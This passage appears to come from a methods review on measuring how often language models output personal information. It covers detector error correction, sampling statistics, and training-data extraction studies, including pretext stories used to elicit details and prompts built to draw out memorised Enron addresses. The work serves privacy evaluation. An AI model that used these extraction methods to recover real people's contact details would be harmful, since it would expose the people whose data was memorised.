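Published studies set very different limits on output length. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) allows 15 new tokens. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) allow 64 per reply in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, where they run ten-turn conversations with older open models trained on the Enron emails. Borkar and colleagues allow 256, and Zhao and Field allow 400. Under the formula, outputs of these lengths would have rates of 0.15%, 0.64%, 2.5% and 3.9%. The number of entities per 1,000 tokens would be about 0.1 in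 all four cases, so that measure is better for comparing outputs of different lengths.

The rate rises more slowly with output length than the formula predicts, because personal details in real text come in clusters, such as a signature with a name, an email address and a phone number. A long output with no details in its first half is therefore less likely than average to have any in its second. The effect of length also depends on the prompt. The 15-token study uses prompts that end in words such as "email:", so the address should come at once and a higher token limit would probably add little.

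For a chatbot, the evaluator must also decide whether an output is one reply or a whole conversation. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of containing an entity, 9.6% of ten-reply conversations contain at least one.

### The wording of the prompt

*VisualLeakBench* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the wording of a request can matter. The researchers showed models pictures of sticky notes with made-up personal details and counted the responses that contained the detail in full. Because the details were in the picture, this tested whether models refuse, not whether they had memorised the details. For 96 of the pictures, the researchers tried three stories: a user who can't read their own handwriting, a data owner who needs the text for compliance, and a user with a visual impairment.

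| Model | Handwriting | Compliance | Visual impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 86.5% | 38.5% | 71.9% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 54.2% | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.5% | 53.1% | 72.9% |
| Grok-4 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 18.8% |

Claude 4 has the highest rate with the first story and the second lowest with the next, so an evaluator who tried only one story could rank it in either place.

The order of the scoring steps had an effect of similar size. On the full set of 500 pictures, Claude 4 disclosed the detail in 74.4% of its responses, usually followed by a privacy warning. Wang and colleagues checked for the detail first, so they counted these responses as leaks. They estimate that checking for refusal phrases first, and counting any response that contained one as safe, would have given a rate of about 28%.

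### Whether the prompt is scanned

Galileo's *Private Identifiable Information* scans the prompt as well as the output for personal information, so its figures partly reflect what users type. The newer IBM library has separate metrics for input and output.

Scanning only the output doesn't remove the prompt's influence, because the model can copy from the prompt. Khaderi and colleagues began their main conversations with twelve words from the header of a real Enron message, which contained 3.9 Enron addresses on average. Between 29% and 53% of the Enron details in the replies, depending on the model, were already in the model's input when it produced them. In a second experiment, whose prompts contained no Enron details, only 12 of the 11,644 Enron details in the replies were already in the input.

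Whether copies are counted can reverse a comparison. Khaderi and colleagues compared a version of Pythia-12B that received the whole conversation with one that received only the latest prompt. The whole-conversation version disclosed 0.84 times as many Enron details as the other when copies were excluded, but about 1.1 times as many when they were included. Its input still contained the addresses from the opening header, so any it repeated later were excluded as copies. The latest-prompt version no longer had the header after the first turn, so the same address could count as a disclosure.

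### Temperature

Temperature controls how often the software draws less probable tokens. At temperature T, it raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a sentence can continue with an email address (probability 0.1) or an ordinary word (0.9). At temperature 0.7, the chance of the address falls to about 0.04. At temperature 0, known as greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, so the address never appears. If the address started with a probability of 0.6, its chance would instead rise to 0.64 at temperature 0.7 and to 1 at temperature 0.

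A lower temperature can therefore raise or lower the rate, and Khaderi and colleagues found both effects. When the models saw only the latest prompt and had no retrieved passages, switching from temperature 0.7 to greedy decoding reduced the average number of Enron details per conversation from 0.51 to 0.02 for GPT-J-6B but raised it from 1.87 to 3.40 for Pythia-12B.

Most of the Pythia-12B figure under greedy decoding comes from repetition. Two of the fixed prompts, including "My office number at Enron is", produced the same replies in all 200 conversations. Those replies contained three Enron details that had not appeared earlier in the conversation, so they added 600 to the total but only three distinct values.

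Borkar and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. On the same 25,000 prompts, sampling produced up to 800 times as many email addresses from the training data. It also produced more email addresses overall, which would raise a detected-entity rate.

### The number of samples

More samples make the detected-entity rate more precise but don't systematically raise or lower it. If 10 of 1,000 outputs contain an entity, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If two tests of this size gave rates of 1.0% and 1.5%, the difference could easily be due to chance. Small tests can't establish that a rate is near zero. When Wang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to protect personal information, it disclosed none of the details in 25 real screenshots, but the confidence interval still reached 13.3%.

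The number of distinct values and the share of a private list that is recovered grow with the number of samples, because each new output can add a value but not remove one. On an older model, Nakka and colleagues extracted the correct email address for 15.6% of people with the best single query, and for 39.0% with 256 queries per person. For another type of prompt, the share rose from 2.6% to 14.0%. However, Lukas and colleagues found that a smaller proportion of the items in a larger sample were real, which makes the results less reliable for an attacker.

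### The choice of classes

In the ten-output example, dropping names and places lowers the rate from 60% to 40%, and counting only account numbers would give 0%. The choice of classes has a similar effect in real data. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes a scan of posts and comments from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Presidio, with some added patterns, marked at least one item in 12,435 of 2,663,967 text fields, or 0.47%. Of the 13,373 marked items, 7,203 were cryptocurrency addresses. Without that class, at most 6,170 fields would be marked, and the rate would be no higher than 0.23%. The scan had no class for people's names, and including them would probably have raised the rate far more than cryptocurrency addresses did. The rate also depends on the unit. A post's title and body are separate fields, and a short title adds to the denominator but rarely contains personal information.

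The overall rate also depends on how many examples of each class the test contains. In the sticky-note test, GPT-5.2 disclosed 38.2% of the details overall. It disclosed about 92% of the birth dates, email addresses and phone numbers, but only about 7% of the details in the other five classes, which include passwords and card numbers. A test with more passwords would have produced a lower overall rate and made the model look safer.

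Including quasi-identifiers also has a large effect. When Zhao and Field treated them as private, along with names and other direct identifiers, the PIPP of their second method rose from 3.25% to 27.31%.

Two detectors rarely cover the same classes of personal information. Of the eleven types in Larson and Leach's audit, only Social Security numbers and ages had a class in all four detectors. Detectors can also apply the same label differently. Galileo counts only full names, while many NER models also mark a first name alone.

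### What a report must state

For its rate to be comparable with another, a report must state:

- the prompts, how the evaluator chose them, and whether they contain personal information;
- the model version, its system prompt, and the temperature and other sampling settings;
- the number of outputs per prompt, their average length and length limit, and the number of empty or refused outputs;
- the detector and its version, threshold and classes, with a separate rate for each class;
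- the numerator and denominator, including whether an output is a reply or a whole conversation;
- whether the detector scanned the prompt, and how the evaluator treated items copied from it;
- whether anyone checked the marked items against real values;
- a confidence interval.

An evaluator can report much of this in a few sentences, as in the following hypothetical example. A named version of Presidio, at a threshold of 0.4, marked an email address or phone number in 61 of 5,000 replies, or 1.22% (95% interval 0.95 to 1.56%). The replies came from 5,000 published prompts at temperature 0.7 and averaged 181 tokens. Twelve replies were empty. Nine of the 61 marked replies contained only items copied from the prompt, and nobody checked whether the items in the other 52 were real.

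Publishing the length of each output and the number of marks in each class would let other researchers compute most other versions of the rate. Khaderi and colleagues released their counts for every turn but withheld the replies, which contain real contact details. Replacing each marked string with an arbitrary number, the same one each time the string appears, would let others count distinct values too.

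## How do detector errors distort the rate, and can they be corrected?

Suppose a detector flags 1.2% of a model's outputs. Some of the flagged outputs contain no personal information, and the detector misses some outputs that do. An evaluator who knows how often the detector makes each mistake can use simple algebra to estimate the true share of outputs that contain personal information. When that share is low, the estimate depends heavily on how often the detector flags text without personal information, which few evaluators measure.

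### The apparent rate

Let p be the true share of outputs that contain PII, meaning anything that a careful reader would accept as a phone number, name or other item of the chosen classes, whether real or invented. Two probabilities describe the detector. Its sensitivity (Se) is the chance that it flags an output that contains PII, and its specificity (Sp) is the chance that it leaves a clean output unflagged. Flagged outputs are either correct detections or false alarms, so the apparent rate a is

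a = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

If 88 of 10,000 outputs contain PII, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.995 flags about 70 of the 88 and about 50 of the 9,912 clean outputs, which gives an apparent rate of 1.2%. More than 40% of the flags are wrong, even though the detector flags only about 0.5% of clean outputs, because clean outputs outnumber those with PII by more than a hundred to one.

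False alarms also keep the apparent rate from falling to zero. This detector would flag 0.5% of outputs from a model that never wrote any PII, which makes privacy measures look less effective than they are. If a filter cut the true rate fiftyfold, from 5% to 0.1%, the apparent rate would fall less than eightfold, from 4.5% to 0.58%.

Sensitivity and specificity here apply to whole outputs, while published detector scores usually apply to single items. A detector that finds each item with probability 0.8, independently of the rest, will flag an output containing three items with probability 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Longer outputs also contain more text that can trigger a false alarm, so sensitivity and specificity measured on short texts don't apply to long ones.

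### Working back to the true rate

Solving the equation for p gives

p = (a + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is, and gave the formula for adjusting it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to language models that grade other models' answers.

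With Se = 0.8 and Sp = 0.995, an apparent rate of 1.2% implies a true rate of 0.007/0.795, or about 0.9%. An apparent rate of 0.5% implies a true rate of zero, since false alarms alone would produce it, and an apparent rate of 0.3% gives a negative estimate. According to the notes to Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, a negative estimate is inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. It can also arise by chance in a small test. For example, a thousand clean outputs produce five false alarms on average, but they can easily produce three.

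The next table shows the true rate implied by an apparent rate of 1.2% under different assumptions.

| | Sp = 0.990 | Sp = 0.995 | Sp = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Se = 0.60 | 0.34% | 1.18% | 1.84% |
| Se = 0.80 | 0.25% | 0.88% | 1.38% |
| Se = 0.95 | 0.21% | 0.74% | 1.16% |

Changing the detector's specificity by less than one percentage point changes the resulting rate more than fivefold, while a 35-point change in sensitivity changes it by a factor of about 1.6.

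The formula fails if Se + Sp = 1, because the detector then flags clean outputs as often as outputs with PII, so its flags carry no information. The formula also requires values of Se and Sp that hold for the outputs being tested. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues suspect that the lack of such values is the largest barrier to using the method.

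Their worked example shows how much the corrected rate depends on specificity. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and was negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no infections. Most of that uncertainty arises because specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

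Applied to model outputs, the variance formula that Edwards and colleagues give is

Var(p) = [a(1 − a)/n + Se(1 − Se)p²/m + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − p)²/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where n is the number of outputs tested, m the number of hand-labelled outputs with PII, and r the number of hand-labelled clean outputs. When PII is rare, p² makes the middle term negligible and the last one can dominate. With 10,000 tested outputs and 2,000 labelled clean ones, the last term in the running example is twice the first, so testing more outputs would help little. Measuring a specificity of 99.5% to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 19,000 clean outputs.

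### Sampling error

The confidence intervals in the previous section, which show how much a rate could vary by chance, are Wilson intervals. For x flags in n outputs, with a = x/n and z = 1.96, the 95% interval is

[a + z²/2n ± z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% confidence interval for the flag rate runs from about 0.2 to 1.2% for 5 flags in 1,000 outputs, and from about 0.7 to 2.1% for 12. The two intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle whether two models differ, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference. Here the difference is 0.7 percentage points, with an interval from −0.1 to 1.5, which includes zero.

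The Wilson interval also gives a sensible range when there are no flags. For 0 flags in 1,000 outputs, it extends from 0 to 0.4%, whereas the simpler textbook interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, has zero width.

Correcting for detector errors shifts and widens the interval. If sensitivity is known to be exactly 0.8 and specificity exactly 0.995, 12 flags in 1,000 outputs imply a true rate between 0.2% and 2.0%, and 5 flags imply one between 0% and 0.8%.

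All these intervals assume independent outputs. Two hundred nearly identical replies to one prompt provide little more information than a single reply. An evaluator who takes several samples per prompt should therefore use the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the data to estimate how much the rate varies. Each redraw should select whole prompts, with all their outputs, instead of individual outputs.

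### Checking a sample of the marks

An evaluator who doesn't know the detector's specificity can label a sample of its marks by hand and scale up the result. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) did this in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, using the Pile, a large public collection of training text. They built a set of pattern detectors called R&R (regexes and rules) and ran it alongside an older set, WIMBD. They labelled 1,750 marks, 250 for each type of item and detector set. They stratified the sample by drawing from each of five kinds of source, such as academic text and dialogue. Multiplying the total number of R&R marks by their precision gives the expected number of correct ones.

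| Type | Marks | Expected correct | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16,389,977 | 12,623,478 | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7,801,628 | 4,411,309 | 57% |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1,275,862 | 278,332 | 22% |
| Same, with country code +1 | 172,326 | 28,987 | 17% |

In a stratified sample, the precision for each kind of source must be weighted by that source's share of all marks. Subramani and colleagues don't describe this weighting, but their figures suggest that they used it. Their later results imply that 81 of the 250 labelled numbers with a country code (32%) were correct, but the expected count corresponds to only 17%. With only 250 labels, a precision of 22% is also uncertain by about five percentage points either way, so the number of ordinary phone numbers could be anywhere from about 210,000 to 340,000.

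WIMBD comes from *What's In My Big Data?*, an earlier audit of ten collections of training data by Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023). They labelled up to 100 detector matches of each type in each collection. Many of the false phone numbers were timestamps, article numbers or property listings. False IP addresses included software versions and section numbers from a New Jersey regulation, and one false email address was the name and version of a software package, remirror/ui@0.7.3.

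The two audits give very different estimates of the number of phone numbers in the Pile. Elazar and colleagues judged 65% of WIMBD's marks to be correct and estimated that the Pile held 38.0 million phone numbers. Subramani and colleagues labelled marks from the same detector on the same collection and judged almost none of them to be correct. Their estimate is less than a hundredth of the earlier one. The estimates for email addresses are much closer, at 19.9 million and 12.6 million. Subramani and colleagues don't explain the difference for phone numbers. The teams may have had different standards for accepting ten digits as a phone number, or their samples may have come from different parts of the Pile.

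### Finding what the detector missed

Labelling more marks would show which precision figure is right, but not how many phone numbers R&R missed. If the Pile contains 38 million phone numbers, R&R found fewer than 1% of them, even though its expected count is a fair estimate of how many of its marks are correct.

The same limit applies to model outputs. In the running example, multiplying 120 flags by a precision of 59% gives about 70 outputs with PII, but the true number is 88. Dividing 70 by the sensitivity of 0.8 would give 88, but measuring sensitivity requires searching unflagged text for PII, and Elazar and colleagues considered sensitivity too hard to estimate for their detectors. In the example, only about 18 of the 9,880 unflagged outputs contain PII. An evaluator who labelled a random 500 of them would expect to find about one, and would find none about 40% of the time.

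Labeling suspicious outputs at a higher rate is more efficient. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that estimates how often users see prohibited content. It uses an automatic risk score to choose which items to label, but never as the label itself. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) similarly uses a model's reported confidence to divide outputs into groups. The confidence scores don't need to be well calibrated, because the estimate relies on random sampling within each group and on weighting each group by its size.

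Suppose that a second, more sensitive detector flags 400 of the 9,880 unflagged outputs. The evaluator labels all 120 original flags, 200 of the 400 suspicious outputs and 300 of the remaining 9,480, and finds PII in 70, 8 and 0 of them. The estimated total is

70 + 400 × 8/200 + 9,480 × 0/300 = 86

This estimate is close to the true 88, but finding no leaks in 300 outputs from the last group is compatible with a leak rate of up to 1.3% in that group, which would add another 120 outputs. To narrow this range, the evaluator would have to label far more of the outputs that look harmless.

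### Comparing two models

A detector's precision depends on the text. The audit by Elazar and colleagues found that precision for phone numbers was 94% on RedPajama, a broad training collection, but 9% on The Stack, a collection of program code, and 7% on image captions. Suppose a detector marks phone numbers in 1% of a general assistant's outputs and 2% of a coding model's. If its precision were 94% for the assistant and 9% for the coding model, the shares of outputs with a correctly marked phone number would be 0.94% and 0.18%, so the apparent rates would rank the two models in the wrong order.

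Precision can differ between two models even when the detector has the same sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) for both. With Se = 0.8 and Sp = 0.995, precision is 89% if 5% of outputs contain PII but only 14% if 0.1% do. If a privacy filter caused that drop, a precision measured before it was installed would be far too high afterwards.

Applying one sensitivity and one specificity to both models avoids that problem, but fails if either value differs between them. Suppose that 0.9% of each model's outputs contain PII, and that the detector's specificity is 0.995 on the first model's outputs but 0.990 on the second's. If the evaluator uses 0.995 for both, the corrected rates are 0.9% and 1.5%, so the second model appears to produce PII about 1.7 times as often even though the true rates are equal.

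*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared correction can increase the error in a comparison. The detectors were language models that graded answers as right or wrong, but the same algebra applies. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. In the raw grades from one of the graders, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate, and after the shared correction it appeared 33.0 points less accurate, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. That grader could barely tell right from wrong in Gemma's answers, where its Se + Sp − 1 was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing by such small numbers magnifies any mismatch between the models' error rates.

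In mathematics, the grader's performance on the two models did not differ significantly. Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead, but the shared correction still put it 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, with confidence intervals, and weakening the conclusion if they are poor or differ between models. PII detectors usually have a much larger sensitivity + specificity − 1 than these graders, so the correction magnifies mismatches less. But when only 1% of outputs contain PII, even a small mismatch in specificity can outweigh the difference between two models.

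### Measuring false alarms on real conversations

Specificity is easier to measure on ordinary conversations, most of which contain no PII, than on benchmarks full of personal details. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, Cisco, October 2026) measured it for four detectors on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which ChatGPT users agreed to share for research. GPT-5 Mini labelled each conversation for 12 classes of PII, following detailed written definitions. For each detector and class, Hsu and Berlin then chose the lowest threshold that falsely flagged no more than 0.1% of conversations.

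The 0.1% limit on false flags applies to each class separately, so a detector that reached it in all 12 classes, always in different conversations, would falsely flag 1.2% of conversations. Reporting a rate for each class avoids this accumulation. A stricter limit also lowers sensitivity. On one benchmark, Hsu and Berlin's detector found phone numbers in 90.4% of the texts that contained them at the 0.1% limit, and in 99.1% at a 0.5% limit.

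Hsu and Berlin found that an evaluator without labels can't set a workable threshold by treating every flag on ordinary conversations as false and limiting flags to 0.1% of conversations. According to their labels, 0.41% of the conversations contained phone numbers, so a detector held to that limit would have to miss at least three quarters of those. Several detectors also gave their maximum score to more than 0.1% of conversations, so no threshold could meet the limit.

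The accuracy of the false-alarm rates depends on GPT-5 Mini's labels, and a stricter or looser definition of PII would change the rates. The choice of labels can have a large effect. On the same benchmark, Hsu and Berlin's detector found 92% of the texts with Social Security numbers when scored against Hsu and Berlin's labels, but only 24% when scored against the original labels, many of which marked digits with nothing nearby to identify them. Using the wrong figure in the Rogan–Gladen formula would put an evaluator's estimate off by a factor of almost four. WildChat conversations also include users' messages, so a specificity measured on them may not hold for model outputs alone. Hsu and Berlin warn that other kinds of traffic may need their own calibration.

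### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. An evaluator labels a random sample of outputs by hand and runs the detector on all of them. In Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the estimate for yes-or-no labels is equivalent to

p = (share flagged among unlabelled outputs) + (share with PII − share flagged, among labelled outputs)

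Suppose that the evaluator labels a random sample of 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs. The detector flags 13 of them, 8 correctly, and misses 2 others that contain PII. It therefore gives a rate of 1.3% in this sample, when the true rate is 1.0%. It flags 107 of the 9,000 unlabelled outputs, or 1.19%, and subtracting the 0.3 percentage point error gives a corrected rate of 0.89%. This method corrects for misses as well as false alarms, whereas checking only the outputs that the detector flagged would not reveal the ones it missed.

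PPI doesn't always give the detector the right weight, so a refinement called PPI++ makes the weight adjustable. It starts with the share of labelled outputs that contain PII, then adds λ times the difference between two flag rates, the rate in the unlabelled outputs minus the rate in the labelled ones. Setting λ to 0 ignores the detector, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. In the running example, the best value is about 0.53. Chen and colleagues' formulas give the following standard errors.

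| Method | Average estimate | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone, uncorrected | 1.20% | 0.11 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with Se and Sp from the 1,000 labels | 0.88% | 0.35 |
| The 1,000 labels alone | 0.88% | 0.30 |
| PPI | 0.88% | 0.28 |
| PPI++ | 0.88% | 0.23 |

The figures for the corrected methods are approximate, because a labelled sample of this size contains only about nine outputs with PII. The uncorrected rate has the smallest standard error but is wrong by 0.32 points on average, and testing more outputs would not reduce this error. Rogan–Gladen does worse than using the human labels alone, and ordinary PPI does only slightly better. PPI++ is as precise as using about 1,700 human labels without a detector.

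PPI remains valid even with a poor detector, but its validity depends on how the evaluator chooses which outputs to label. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the method, requires the labelled and unlabelled data to come from the same population. An evaluator who labels only flagged outputs, or only those that users complained about, breaks this condition. Training the detector on the labelled outputs, which Song and colleagues call double-dipping, is also ruled out because it would make the detector look more accurate on those outputs than on others and the confidence interval too narrow. Choosing the detector's threshold on the same outputs carries a similar risk.

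### Why a corrected rate is not a leak rate

All these methods estimate how often outputs contain text that a labeller would accept as PII. Such text includes invented and published details, so even a perfect correction would not give the rate of leaks. Elazar and colleagues likewise don't claim to estimate how sensitive the items they counted were.

The same correction would work for leaks if the labels recorded leaks, but labellers would have to trace each string to its origin. Invented values would also count as false alarms, so the detector's specificity would depend on how often each model makes up personal details. A correction based on one model's outputs could then be badly wrong for another, even if both wrote the same kind of text.

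## How many of the detected items are real?

Even a perfect detector can't tell an invented address from a real one. To separate them, researchers look up the detected strings in the model's training data. If E is the set of strings that the detector marks in the outputs and G is a reference list of real values, then

verified share = |E ∩ G| / |E|

Published values for the share of detected items that are real range from under 1% to 86%. The models differ in how much they memorised, but much of the variation comes from differences in the prompts, what the researchers count and how much text the reference list covers.

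### Building a reference list

The simplest case is a model with public training data. Makhlouf and colleagues tested seven models trained on the Pile, which contains a processed copy of the Enron emails. They collected the email addresses and phone numbers in the original messages and kept only those that also occur in the Pile's copy, because the processing had removed some and a model can't memorise text that isn't in its training data. This left 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers. They ignored capitalisation in email addresses and compared phone numbers by their ten digits alone, so (214) 555-0134 and 214.555.0134 count as one number.

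Many developers keep their training data secret, so researchers need a substitute. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) combined four public collections of training text, including the Pile, into a nine-terabyte dataset. They searched it with a suffix array, which lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. A program can then find any string that occurs in the text by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. The array took up 45 terabytes, and the evaluation took three weeks on one large machine.

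Names have no fixed format, so pattern matching can't find them in the training data. Lukas and colleagues instead ran the same entity detectors on the training data and the outputs, then compared the strings detected in each.

### Extraction as a game

Lukas and colleagues define extraction as a game with four steps:

1. A challenger draws records from some source of text and trains a model on them.
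2. The detector marks the PII in those records, which gives the set G.
3. An attacker who hasn't seen the records queries the model. The attacker knows how the challenger trained it, what kind of text the records contain and how many items are in G.
4. The attacker submits a set E with no more items than G.

Two averages over repeated games describe the result:

precision = |E ∩ G| / |E|

recall = |E ∩ G| / |G|

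Precision is the share of detected items that are verified as real, and recall is the share of the private items that the attacker recovered. An attacker could guess some private items without the model, for example by submitting a list of common names. The definition therefore includes the attacker's advantage, which is the recall minus the best recall achievable without querying the model.

In the experiments, which used the now very old GPT-2, Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned the model on three collections of text. They then generated 15,000 texts of 256 tokens from an empty prompt, or about four million tokens. The results for people's names with GPT-2 Large were:

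| Fine-tuning text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights cases | 29.6% | 23.0% |
| Enron emails | 35.4% | 7.2% |
| Reviews of healthcare facilities | 14.3% | 13.6% |

The court cases contained 16,133 distinct names. If recall was calculated over all of them, the model reproduced about 3,700 of them among the roughly 12,500 names it wrote. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise, reduced both precision and recall on the court cases to about 3%.

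GPT-2's training data already contained many names before the fine-tuning, especially those of famous people. Lukas and colleagues therefore generated another 13 million tokens from the original public model and excluded every name that appeared in them. The remaining names are more likely to have come from the court cases, but the exclusion also removes some real leaks. Their example is a statement that Barack Obama has Alzheimer's disease, which could disclose sensitive information even though his name is public. The exclusion would also hide a leak about a private person who shares the actor Jim Carrey's name.

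Using the same detector on the training data and the output creates another problem. If it misses an unusual surname in both, the leak isn't counted, which is why Lukas and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on leakage. Errors can also add matches, because the comparison shows that a string occurs in the training data but not that it is PII. For example, a detector that mistakes a ship's name for a person's in a court case may make the same mistake in the output, and the match then counts as a leaked name.

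### Why the verified share falls as the sample grows

On the court cases, precision for the same model fell from 50% after 500,000 generated tokens to 30% after four million, while recall rose to 23%. Precision fell because the researchers counted each distinct name only once, and models tend to repeat real names but keep generating new invented ones.

Suppose every output contains one name. Half the time it is one of 100 real names, all equally likely, and half the time it is one of a million invented names. After 100 outputs, the evaluator can expect 39 distinct real names and 50 invented ones, a verified share of 44%. After 1,000 outputs, the evaluator can expect 99 real names and about 500 invented ones, and the share falls to 17%. If the evaluator counted every occurrence instead of distinct names, the share would be about 50% at both points.

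A test on newer models fits this pattern. In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) followed the same procedure on the court cases with GPT-2 and with small models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Precision ranged from 38.6% to 60.8% and recall from 3.0% to 11.0%. GPT-2 Large had the highest recall, but it was less than half of what Lukas and colleagues had measured. Hughes and colleagues ran 10,000 queries instead of 15,000, which should raise precision and lower recall. They also trained the models for a different length of time and included locations and race as well as names, so the number of queries probably explains only part of the difference.

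The names that appear early are the ones that the model is most likely to write. Lukas and colleagues call the expected probability of producing a particular item C its extractability:

extractability(C) = Σ Pr(S) × Pr(C | S)

The sum covers every text S that could come before C, which is too many to compute. One estimate is the share of generated texts that contain C, but a rare name may not appear even once unless the sample is enormous. A quicker method takes the places where the model wrote any name and averages the probability that it would have written C there instead. If the model wrote names in three places, and the probabilities of "Nora Whitfield" in those places were 0.004, 0.0001 and 0.0019, the estimate would be 0.002. The method's estimates correlated with how often names actually appeared, but it wrongly rated some names as impossible to extract.

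Sample size can also change which model looks worse. Nasr and colleagues counted distinct 50-token passages that open models copied from public training text. After a billion tokens, Pythia-1.4B had produced 811,384 such passages and GPT-J-6B had produced 591,475. With far larger samples the order reversed, because Pythia-1.4B began to repeat itself sooner.

An evaluator can estimate how close a model is to that point with the Good–Turing method. In the method's simplest form, the chance that the next verified item is new is roughly the share of verified occurrences whose value has appeared only once. If 400 verified occurrences include 120 such values, the chance is about 30%. Nasr and colleagues used a more elaborate version to predict the total number of memorised passages, and found that its estimates were much too low unless the sample was already very large.

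### A model can write more addresses but fewer real ones

Makhlouf and colleagues gave each model 5,000 blank email headers per run and counted the distinct strings in the form of an email address. These are averages over three runs:

| Model | Email-like strings | Found in the Enron list | Verified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 379 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6,382 | 263 | 4.1% |
| GPT-J-6B | 4,963 | 374 | 7.5% |

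Pythia-1.4B generated 29% more email-like strings than GPT-J-6B, but GPT-J-6B generated 42% more real addresses. An evaluator who counted only the strings would conclude that Pythia-1.4B leaked more. The reversal is likely but not certain, because each model was run only three times and the 95% intervals for real addresses overlap slightly (218 to 308 for Pythia-1.4B and 299 to 449 for GPT-J-6B). These figures count strings rather than outputs that contain at least one, so the detected-entity rates might rank the models differently.

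The same researchers reran a test by Zeng and colleagues, who had reported 245 email addresses and 27 phone numbers from 5,000 prompts to GPT-Neo-1.3B. The prompts led up to a contact detail, for example by ending in "please send an email to".

| | Zeng and colleagues | Rerun: all strings | Rerun: found in the Enron list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 245 | 1,632 ± 170 | 27 ± 9 |
| Phone numbers | 27 | 939 ± 29 | 15 ± 10 |

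The verified shares are 1.7% for email addresses and 1.6% for phone numbers. Makhlouf and colleagues treat the earlier figures as counts of unverified strings. If that is right, the rerun found nearly seven times as many email-like strings and 35 times as many phone-like ones. The rerun used a different sampling method, mixed the email and phone prompts together and didn't search for web addresses. A count of detected strings can therefore be hard to reproduce, even with the same model and pool of prompts.

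Sentences that asked for an address also produced few real ones. When prompted with blank email headers instead, GPT-Neo-1.3B produced an average of 172 real addresses per run, more than six times as many. Makhlouf and colleagues think this is because a blank header resembles the start of the emails in the training data. Prompts taken from the opening words of actual training emails did no better, at 163.

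The verified share, reported alone, can be as misleading as the number of strings. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* describes a test in which three multilingual models received general requests such as "Please list some personal email addresses", with no name or other detail to work from. The models were trained on mC4, a public collection of web text. For each of 32 languages, the researchers generated 20,000 continuations for email addresses and 20,000 for phone numbers.

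| Model size (parameters) | Real email addresses | Verified share | Real phone numbers | Verified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 140 | 0.29% | 2,074 | 0.28% |
| 1.3 billion | 217 | 0.34% | 2,015 | 0.23% |
| 560 million | 19 | 0.62% | 16 | 0.77% |

The smallest model had the highest shares of candidates verified as real, but it produced by far the fewest real items because it wrote so few candidates of any kind.

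The researchers call these shares true positive rates, a term that usually means recall, and don't state the denominator. The figures are consistent with dividing by the number of generated candidates, which would be about 48,000 email addresses and 740,000 phone numbers for the largest model. If so, roughly one candidate in 350 was real. The denominator can't be the number of continuations, because 140 out of 640,000 is only 0.02%.

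The researchers conclude that leakage without cues is negligible. That is reasonable if the concern is an attacker, who would have to pick out the real items from hundreds of thousands of false ones. It is less reassuring for the holders of the 2,074 phone numbers, although some of them are probably businesses.

A privacy defense can also raise the verified share while reducing leakage. Hughes and colleagues combined differential privacy with a method that disables the connections in a model that contribute most to reproducing PII. For GPT-2 Large, recall fell to about 1% while precision rose to about 80%, so the model output very few private items, but an attacker could trust most of them. A report therefore needs to include the number of verified items, or the recall, alongside the verified share.

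### Why published shares run from under 1% to 86%

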